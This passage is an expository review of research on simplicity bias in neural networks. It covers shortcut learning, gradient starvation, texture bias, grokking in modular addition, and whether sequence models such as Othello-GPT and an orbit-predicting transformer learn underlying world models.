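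Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that followed the crescents. When the points were shifted slightly, leaving a gap of 0.1 that a straight line could pass through, the network relied on horizontal position alone, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

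Their formal result concerns very wide networks. The features are directions in the network's response to the training data, each with a strength s. Let z_j be the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0

which means that strengthening feature i leaves the network responding less to feature j. Pezeshki and colleagues prove this for two-way classification with weight decay and two weakly coupled features, where i is the stronger. The linear networks of the previous section, trained with squared error on uncorrelated inputs, eventually learned their weak links too. Cross-entropy couples the features, and this coupling can turn an order of learning into a lasting bias.

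The name "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018), which studied features of unequal frequency. In that setting, a feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of one present in only some.

Experiments on photographs give some support. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, only 0.85% of the training images show blond men. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on it to tell blond from dark hair, and the network scored 94.6% on average but 40.4% on its worst group. Their other well-known test, Coloured MNIST, is weaker evidence for simplicity bias. The network has to sort digits into low and high. Each digit's colour agrees with its label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in testing, and ordinary training gives 23.7% test accuracy. But a quarter of the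 labels are wrong by design, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour is therefore the more reliable feature in training, and a learner with no preference for simplicity would use it too.

Pezeshki and colleagues argue that starvation is not always harmful, because neglecting weaker features may prevent overfitting if the dominant feature stays reliable. They illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so it gets no further gradient for learning chess, even though the book contains the positions and moves it would need.

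### Availability against predictivity

When two features each predict the label imperfectly, the statistically optimal classifier often uses both, so using a shortcut is not always a mistake. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore define *shortcut bias* as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it.

They generated data from a core feature and a shortcut feature, each drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on the label. Moving a feature's two centres further apart raises its predictivity. They raised a feature's availability by multiplying it by a larger number before mixing it into the 100 inputs. They call this *amplification*. They could also lower availability by passing a feature through random nonlinear layers, which makes it harder to recover.

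Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever feature was amplified more. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. In one setting, where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification, the bias grew with network depth. Linear networks showed little bias, but one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it.

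They also derive the trade-off for a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of each class's centre from zero. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28 and one of 0.85 to μ ≈ 1.04, so the network becomes more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is amplified about 24% more than the other. In a linear network, amplification makes no difference. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias. The difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so it could be very small when the two products are nearly equal.

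Hermann and colleagues then experimented with Waterbirds, holding the bird's predictivity at 0.99 while raising the background's. As they did so, a ResNet18's accuracy on images where the two conflict fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of the accuracy.

This result supports the shortcut view, but some shortcuts may be due to a feature's size or strength rather than its simplicity. A lake that fills the frame contributes more pixels than a small one, but it is no simpler, whether simplicity is measured by the number of linear pieces or by the length of the program needed to recognise it.

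Availability is also hard to separate from predictivity in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimates availability from the kernel that describes a very wide network, and finds that measured availability rises with a shortcut's correlation to the label. In Waterbirds, the large excess of land birds over water birds acted as a further shortcut, and the measure could miss a shortcut that the network learned after another.

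### When the true feature is simple and fully reliable

In the examples so far, the core feature was complex, faint or imperfect. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, remove these disadvantages and find that models still rely on shortcuts. In their tasks, the core feature predicts the label perfectly with a linear boundary, while the shortcut is binary and right only some of the time.

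In the simplest task with a core feature and a shortcut, the core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the shortcut agrees with the label with probability p. The data occupy the four corners of a rectangle, so the boundary with the largest margin depends only on the core feature, however often the shortcut agrees. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two reasons why real training gives a different result.

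They call the first a *geometric skew*. Real classes are spread out, and the weights needed to separate them with a fixed margin grow as the number of examples grows, perhaps because larger samples contain more hard cases. A shortcut offers a cheaper solution. The classifier can use it for the majority of examples, where it is right, and put just enough weight on the core feature to correct the minority. Let r be the weight norm needed to separate the minority using the core feature alone, divided by the norm needed to separate all the examples that way. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the largest-margin linear classifier satisfies

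1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If separating the minority requires only 4% of the full norm, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. As r approaches zero, this lower bound approaches 1, and reversing the shortcut can then cause an error by changing a margin of 1 to −1. If the minority is as hard to separate as the whole dataset, r = 1 and the upper bound is zero.

Weight norm predicts the preference for the shortcut here, because the mixed rule needs smaller weights than the correct one. The geometric skew is therefore also a form of simplicity bias when simplicity is measured by weight norm. Counting linear pieces would not predict the preference, because both features have linear boundaries.

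The *statistical skew* can affect even the four-corner dataset. In the first step of gradient descent, the core feature's weight grows in proportion to 1 and the shortcut's in proportion to 2p − 1 (again for a shortcut of ±1). With p = 0.95, the shortcut's weight therefore grows 90% as much as the core feature's. Later steps could correct this, but by then the model classifies most examples correctly and the gradients have shrunk, as in gradient starvation. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's share of the output falls only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is training time. At that rate, the share at t = 1,000 does not halve until t = 1,000,000.

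To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues started with balanced data in which the shortcut was uninformative. They then copied the examples where the shortcut was right until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no new points, so the geometry of the data stayed the same. Networks trained on the enlarged dataset still relied more on the shortcut, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The proofs cover only linear classifiers, and the researchers expect deep networks to fail in other ways too.

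### Harm in balanced data

A preference for what is easy may also do damage when there is no obvious shortcut. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, use datasets with an easy group and a hard group of equal size, where group membership does not predict the label. They measure the gap in test accuracy between the groups, first with a separate model trained on each group and then with one model trained on both. The *amplification factor* is the second gap divided by the first, so a gap that grows from 10 points to 15 gives a factor of 1.5.

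Bell and Sagun trained a ResNet-18 on a single two-way task that combined an easy group (flowers versus aquatic mammals) with a hard group (medium-sized mammals versus carnivores). The network learned the easy group much faster, although it eventually fitted the training images of both groups perfectly. Its test accuracy on the hard group stayed lower, and the gap was wider than separate training would predict. They found similarly widened gaps between racial groups when models estimated age from faces (the FairFace dataset), and between income groups when models recognised household objects (Dollar Street).

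The difficult groups would have been hard to predict from the data. Across pairs of CIFAR-100 classes, the distance between the two classes' average images explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty, and which pairs were hard varied between models. Balancing a dataset therefore does not guarantee equal performance. It is less certain that simplicity bias is the cause, because two tasks that share a network can also interfere for other reasons.

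### Texture and word overlap

Two findings from 2018 and 2019 did much to make shortcuts a central worry. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, that had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, one of the networks tested, gave the texture 77.9% of the time.

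The same architecture can learn to rely on shape. When Geirhos and colleagues trained it on images repainted in the styles of random paintings, which makes texture useless for predicting the label, it classified by shape 81% of the time. Networks limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still included the right label in their top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images. Local detail is enough to classify much of ImageNet, so a network can do well in training without learning overall shape.

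Later studies have cast doubt on the test. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, and included colours and pieces of outline. Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a coarse grid to disrupt overall shape and a fine one to disrupt local shape as well. They smoothed surfaces to reduce texture. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

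| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The older network depended mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and much less on texture. A modern training recipe removed much of this dependence without changing the architecture. The method is flawed because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling adds artificial edges. Some modern training also alters images in similar ways, which could make those networks look more robust than they are.

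Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that the original mixed images are often unrecognisable. Convolutional networks that could answer with any ImageNet class identified the shape in only 4% of them and the texture in 21%. The ratio of shape answers to texture answers does not reflect these low rates, because a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

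Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested shape recognition without using the shape-bias ratio. They arranged the same 16 square patches in two ways to make pictures of different things, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model scores only if it recognises both, so local detail alone is not enough. Of two models with the same architecture and about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the one trained on ordinary labels scored 23.6% and the one trained to match images with text scored 77.8%. Training on repainted images, which had greatly raised the shape-bias ratio, hardly changed this score.

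The early claim about texture was therefore too specific, but networks can still reach high accuracy using local detail while missing the overall shape. How much they do this depends heavily on training. These studies measure which cues a network uses but not whether those cues are simpler, so they support the simplicity-bias argument only indirectly.

The finding about language comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A crude rule is to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The rule wrongly implies that "the doctor paid the actor" follows from "the doctor was paid by the actor". In the standard training set, 2,158 examples support the rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right about 89% of the time when it applies.

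McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate HANS, a test set in which this rule and two narrower versions of it fail half the time. Four models, including the language model BERT, did well on the ordinary test. On HANS they almost always answered yes, and where the right answer was no, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Both the training data and the architecture seem to have contributed. The training data contained few contradicting examples, but a model that also received each sentence's grammatical structure as input did better on some cases after training on the same data. These results come from 2019 models and are weak evidence about current language models.

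### From constructed data to photographs

Shah and colleagues built their data so that the features separate cleanly, and they only conjecture that their findings hold more widely. This design probably accounts for part of the result. A slab feature can have no overall correlation with the label, so a network gets almost no early signal from it. Most natural features are less extreme. For example, a long bill is some evidence for a water bird even before a network has learned anything else about bills.

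Networks trained on photographs show less extreme reliance on shortcuts. A network that used only the background in Waterbirds would get almost every water bird on land wrong, but the ResNet50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained got 60% right on its worst combination of bird and background. The CelebA network would have scored near zero on blond men if it had used only gender, but it scored 40.4%. Both networks relied heavily on the shortcut but also used other information. For photographs, the result closest to exclusive reliance on a shortcut is the three-dimensional projection that Morwani and colleagues found for Waterbirds, but its dimensions may combine information about the bird and the background.

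The weaker claim, that networks use simple or available features more than they should, has support beyond the slab datasets. Hermann and colleagues found this on Waterbirds by comparing networks with an optimal classifier, and Nagarajan and colleagues found it when the core features were linear and perfectly reliable. Waterbirds images are also artificial, since they are collages, but CelebA consists of ordinary photographs.

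Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied what happens to the core features inside the network. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained copies in which some blocks learned from data with a shortcut and the rest from data without one. This let them separate two effects: blocks can *encode* the shortcut, making it easy for later layers to use, and they can *forget* the core features, leaving later layers unable to recover them.

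Several blocks contributed to the shortcut. Encoding built up gradually through the earlier and middle blocks, and forgetting was concentrated near the end. In one Waterbirds experiment, training on images whose backgrounds nearly always matched the bird raised a ResNet-18's error on images with random backgrounds from 2.1% to 18.2%. A rule that used only the background would get about half of those images wrong. When only the last layer learned from data without the shortcut, about two-thirds of the added error disappeared, so the earlier layers must have kept much of the information about the birds.

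This differs from the slab experiments, where networks ignored the complex features completely, but the networks also had different starting points. Tsoy and Konstantinov's networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they probably had useful features for recognising birds before they saw any skewed data. A network that starts from random weights has to learn those features while the shortcut is already reducing the gradient.

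## The case that simplicity bias produces general mechanisms

A network can fit its training data by storing each answer separately or by learning a rule that produces all of them. Stored answers take more space with every new example, while the rule stays the same length. In addition modulo 113, for example, the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. There are 12,769 possible questions, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits to write down, so a table with 30% of the answers needs about 26,000 bits. A program that adds the numbers and takes the remainder might need 200 bits. On those figures, the program is shorter than the table once there are 30 or more examples.

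With enough varied data, the general mechanism should also become simpler than a shortcut that sometimes fails, because the shortcut needs a growing list of exceptions. But if the shortcut is right on the whole training set, as the linear feature was in Shah and colleagues' slab data, more data of the same kind does not make it more complex.

### Learning as a search for programs

Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), the fullest recent statement of this view, proposes that deep learning works because it is a feasible way to search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here means a solution built from small steps that each take only a few inputs. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that weights every possible program by its length, favouring short ones. Its total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant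 that depends on the predictor's complexity. No computer can carry it out exactly, and even approximate versions take exponential time.

Furman's direct evidence comes from researchers who have studied the internal workings of networks. The clearest example is modular addition. Another is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues traced a dog-head detector back to detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The same edge detectors help detect many objects, much as a program reuses a subroutine.

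The indirect evidence starts with a result from approximation theory: approximating arbitrary smooth functions of d inputs with error ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures smoothness. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, that is 10⁵ parameters for ten inputs and 10⁵⁰ for a hundred. Image networks have up to a million inputs and work with far fewer parameters, so the functions they learn must have special structure. Furman argues that this structure is composition from small steps, but grants that the theorem doesn't show this. Furman also cites an experiment in which the same network generalised from real labels but only memorised random ones, as one would expect if a short program existed only for the real labels.

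Furman concedes that this evidence shows only that networks can learn programs, not that they usually do. The hypothesis also has two gaps. Nobody has defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights, where one can move smoothly from program A to program B with no obvious point where A stops and B begins. And nobody can explain how gradient descent, which uses only local information, would find short programs when every known general search for them is impractically slow.

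One commenter on the essay raised parity as an example of the second gap. Learning the parity of k unknown bits among n takes a network roughly n^k operations, which for n = 50 is 125,000 when k = 3 but about 10¹⁷ when k = 10. Furman agreed and added a stronger example, pseudorandom functions. These have short programs, but gradient descent can't learn them in any practical time, because a method that could would break modern cryptography. So the existence of a short program doesn't guarantee that training can find it.

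Another commenter observed that all networks of one architecture are programs of the same length, since they have the same number of weights at the same precision, and suggested that the real claim is about simple functions. Furman replied that two networks can compute the same function by different methods and then respond differently to further training. The commenter also noted that architecture and data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples) affect how well networks generalise. A universal preference for short programs would not obviously explain these effects.

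### Modular addition and grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network adds modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 30% of the possible addition problems. It soon solved all of those but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. This late jump is called *grokking*, and Power and colleagues first reported it on similar tasks.

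The trained network adds numbers as angles:

1. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. This places the numbers around a circle.
2. It combines the two inputs with trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y, which gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. Full turns drop out automatically. With k = 1, for example, 100 + 30 comes to 130/113 of a turn, which is the same point as 17/113, and 17 is the correct remainder.
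3. It gives each possible answer c a score, in which each frequency contributes a multiple of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). For the correct answer, every cosine equals 1.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would not be enough, because with k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. With all five weighted equally, that answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

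This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the output, but improved when they removed everything else, with the loss falling by 70%. The network therefore depends on this method and little else.

The circuit behind the sudden jump in accuracy formed gradually, between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while test performance remained poor. Accuracy rose only in the next phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, these networks did not grok at all. Two kinds of simplicity bias therefore favoured different solutions. The order of learning favoured memorisation, which was quicker to learn, while the penalty on weights later favoured the rule because it needed smaller weights.

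Researchers have since found related circuits in other settings. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the analysis to other group operations, which are rules for combining elements that generalise addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, also learned to do modular addition using trigonometric identities when the numbers were pictures.

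*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks multiply modulo a prime much as they add, using a few frequencies. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. The paper says multiplication had looked like an exception because the Fourier transform was applied to the numbers instead of their exponents, which made the networks seem to use every frequency at once.

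### Why the rule displaces the table

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch by comparing two circuits inside the same network, one that memorises and one that follows the rule. Training minimises

cross-entropy loss + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the weight norm and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is correct, the first term keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. Higher confidence normally takes larger weights, which increases the second term. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces high confidence with small weights. If the rule is more efficient than the table, gradient descent can lower the total by strengthening the rule and weakening the table, although both already fit the data.

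Grokking also requires the efficient circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues varied efficiency and learning speed separately in a simplified simulation. Test loss fell late when the rule-learning circuit was slower but more efficient, and never fell when it was slower and less efficient. There was no delay when both circuits learned at the same speed.

The table should become less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store more answers. Varma and colleagues measured this by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric rule. For the same confidence, the memorising networks needed larger weights when they had more examples, while the size of the weights needed for the rule did not depend on the size of the training set.

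The table should then need smaller weights than the rule when the number of examples is below some critical value, and a network that has learned the rule should lose it if further training uses fewer examples than that. Varma and colleagues confirmed this and called it *ungrokking*. They took networks that had learned from all the questions and continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other questions dropped to near zero. The strength of weight decay did not affect the subset size at which this happened, as the theory predicts, since weight decay penalises weights equally in both circuits. Ungrokking differs from ordinary forgetting, which usually involves training on something new, because the only change here was the removal of examples.

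Near the critical training set size, the circuit that memorises answers and the circuit that computes the rule should be evenly matched. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above the estimated critical size, at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, including one at 83%. A table of 1,500 answers takes about 10,000 bits, far more than a short program for addition. Networks therefore start to favour the rule only with much more training data than a count of program bits would suggest, because which solution they learn depends on the weights each one requires.

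The theory is incomplete, since other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. They also point out that modular addition is unusual in having two clearly separated kinds of solution. A language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on that vary widely in speed and efficiency, so we should not expect such a clean switch there.

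### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line, sometimes in several directions at once. The legal moves depend on the whole board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the earlier ones. They gave it neither a board nor the rules. Its vocabulary was 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can move, and its main training set was games of randomly chosen legal moves.

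After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on those games was still only 0.02%.

To test whether the model tracked the board, the researchers trained *probes*, small separate networks that predict the state of each square from the model's internal activations. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on a model with random weights, so their accuracy came from what the model had learned in training and not just from the probes themselves.

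A probe could still detect information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations mid-game until the probe's output for one disc changed, then checked whether the model's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 such cases, they counted each missed legal move and each included illegal move as an error. When the altered board could arise in a real game, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Training included none of these impossible positions, so the edited state must have been feeding into a general procedure for finding moves.

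The first probes had to be nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes are enough if they are trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the result beyond one architecture. They trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that did not need labelled boards.

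The board summarises the game compactly. Recording which of three states each of the 64 squares is in takes about 101 bits, and this record contains nearly everything in the move history that matters for the next move. It is therefore plausible that simplicity bias produced the representation, but none of these experiments tested this by varying the bias. Later tests also raise doubts about how fully such models learn the game's rules.

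### When a low-degree bias recovers the hidden variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove a theorem in which simplicity bias causes a network to learn a general mechanism. Suppose d hidden bits z generate the observed bits x through an invertible function. The network receives only x and must solve many tasks, each of which is a function of the hidden bits. It could solve each task directly from x, or it could first convert x into an internal representation and solve all the tasks from that. Both approaches can fit the data perfectly, so the data alone don't determine which one the network learns.

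The cost of a solution is the total degree of all the functions in it, with degree as defined earlier: the number of bits in the largest product that the function needs. Take three hidden bits, and let the observed bits be

x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₁z₂, x₃ = z₁z₃

Each bit is +1 or −1, so z₁ times itself is always 1, which gives z₂ = x₁x₂ and z₃ = x₁x₃. For simplicity, assume each task is to compute a single product of hidden bits.

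| Task | Degree from hidden bits | Degree from observed bits |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 1 |
| z₂ | 1 | 2 |
| z₃ | 1 | 2 |
| z₁z₂ | 2 | 1 |
| z₁z₃ | 2 | 1 |
| z₂z₃ | 2 | 2 |
| z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

If all seven tasks are equally common, neither set of bits has an advantage. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that all representations that keep all the information are equally good on average over all possible tasks. The hidden bits gain an advantage if tasks about single hidden bits are more common. If these are the only tasks, each costs 1 from the hidden bits and 5/3 on average from the observed bits. Recovering the hidden bits adds a one-off cost of 5 (1 for z₁ and 2 each for z₂ and z₃), but by the eighth task the total cost is still lower than using the observed bits directly. Zhang and colleagues also prove that an intermediate representation never reduces the cost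 of a single task.

In the main theorem, each task is a random function whose maximum degree is drawn at random, with every value from 1 to d possible. Simple tasks are therefore somewhat more common than in a uniform draw of functions. As the number of tasks approaches infinity, the simplest solution recovers the hidden bits exactly, except possibly for their order and signs.

The assumptions are strong. Every combination of hidden bits must occur, and training must find the solution with the lowest total degree. The draw must also sometimes set the maximum degree at 1, so that the answer is one of the hidden bits, possibly with its sign reversed. The three-bit example shows why this last condition is needed. If the maximum is always 2 or 3, the tasks come either from the first six rows of the table, whose degrees total 9 in both columns, or from all seven, whose degrees total 12 in both.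 The observed bits then give the same total degree as the hidden ones. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that such cases are rare with more bits.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, access to the hidden bits helps with distribution shift. In the three-bit example, suppose the task is z₂ and at most one hidden bit is −1 in any training example. The formula 1 − x₁ + x₂ then gives the right answer on all the training data, but it returns 3 instead of −1 when z₁ and z₂ are both −1. A low-degree bias applied directly to the observed bits favours this formula because it has degree 1, whereas the true rule, x₁x₂, has degree 2. If earlier tasks have already led the network to represent z₂, the correct rule also has degree 1, and the wrong formula loses its advantage. The same bias can therefore produce a shortcut or a general mechanism, depending on what the network has already learned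 to represent.

Architecture matters because it determines which functions are simple for a network to compute. The theorem measures complexity in products of bits, but in a network built from other components, some high-degree products may be simple and some single bits may be complex. Zhang and colleagues show that the simplest representation can then be a scrambled version of the hidden bits. In their Boolean experiments, training on 64 tasks recovered the hidden bits much better than training on one, but these networks used squaring as their activation function. Preliminary runs were very sensitive to that choice, and ordinary ReLU networks do not have a pure low-degree bias.

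ReLU networks have a similar problem with curves. They build functions out of straight pieces, so their simplest fit to a parabola over a limited range becomes inaccurate outside it. Replacing half of the ReLU units with squaring and identity units greatly improved predictions outside the training range. A similar change to a transformer improved its predictions for falling and colliding balls with unfamiliar sizes and speeds. The original and modified transformers both fitted the training data almost perfectly, so a better fit to that data doesn't explain the improvement.

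### Small tasks with exact rules

All the clean cases have an exact rule and data without noise, and modular addition also has no useful shortcut. Classifying photographs of birds has none of these advantages. Nanda and colleagues caution that their analysis took much manual work and that larger models use many more circuits for much harder tasks. The evidence shows that networks can learn general mechanisms in favourable conditions, but gives little indication of how often they do so when the data also contain an easy shortcut.

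Furman answers that large networks may contain equally orderly programs that current tools can't read. Furman compares this to a study that applied neuroscience methods to a chip running Atari games. Disabling single transistors revealed little about the games, even though the chip was running programs. The multiplication circuit is a small real example, since it looked disordered until someone used the right transform. But as a general defence, this argument makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because supporters can blame the tools for any failure to find a program.

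More direct evidence may come from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), which proposes as a working hypothesis that most individual neurons in large models are understandable. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job.

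If the figures hold up, they weaken the objection that only toy networks have parts that people can understand. They don't show whether those parts form general mechanisms. A neuron that detects lakes would be easy to understand, but a network that used it to classify birds in the Waterbirds dataset would be relying on a shortcut.

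## Do accurate sequence models learn the laws behind their data?

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applied to other problems. A network trained to predict sequences could learn either kind of knowledge. If simplicity bias favours general mechanisms, a network trained on data generated by a compact law should learn that law. If it favours shortcuts, the network may learn easier rules that predict just as well on the training distribution but are of little use elsewhere.

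### What a state read-out leaves open

Li and colleagues showed, by probing and editing Othello-GPT, that it represents the board and uses it to find legal moves. But the network might not rely on the board when it learns a new task, such as judging which player has more discs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out that activations can contain many quantities, and probing can't show which one governs how the network extrapolates.

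A network can also represent the current state correctly but mispredict how it will change. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed this with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They gave a planning program the exact state but added noise to its predictions of the next state. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the program performed worse.

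Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested three leading systems that learn to predict the effects of actions, using simple control tasks. None solved its task by modelling the dynamics accurately. One of them, TD-MPC2, did well on the pole task using images as input, although its forecasts were almost unrelated to what happened. It had also learned to estimate rewards and choose good actions directly, which made up for the bad forecasts. When they removed those parts and planned with the forecasts alone, performance dropped sharply.

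### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues test extrapolation directly. They postulate a world model, a rule φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. In Othello, x is a list of moves and φ(x) is the resulting board. They then build a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state, for instance by giving each board a random label of 0 or 1. They continue training, or fine-tune, a copy of the network on this dataset and record its predictions for other inputs. For Othello, they use 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

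A board that the dataset leaves out could have either label, so no single prediction for it is right or wrong. But every learner has to favour some functions over others, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, and the pattern of predictions across many copies shows which ones this network favours. Let m_D(x) be the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

R-IB = Pr[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

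D-IB = 1 − Pr[ m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

where the probabilities run over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB is high if inputs in the same state get the same prediction. D-IB is high if inputs in different states often get different ones.

This example uses four lists of moves, a, b, c and d. Lists a and b lead to one board, and c and d lead to another. Lists a and d end with one move, and b and c end with another. Each dataset has labels for only a and c, so there are four possible datasets. The table shows two learners' predictions for a, b, c and d, in that order.

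| Labels given for a and c | Learner that uses the board | Learner that uses the last move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Both learners fit every dataset perfectly. The learner that uses the board always gives a and b the same answer, and likewise c and d, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 0.5, because two boards with random labels get the same label half the time. The learner that uses the last move has an R-IB of 0.5. Its predictions for different boards agree 75% of the time, so its D-IB is 0.25. The probe needs both scores because a learner that gave every input the same answer would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

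### An orbit model without a law of gravity

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting stars and wrote each solar system as a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million such sequences. Its predictions for new solar systems were very accurate. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming the planet stays still.

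Under Newton's laws, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. Because the outputs are continuous, the researchers compared the network with an oracle, a simple model given the true state. The network's predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in nearly the same state.

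They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

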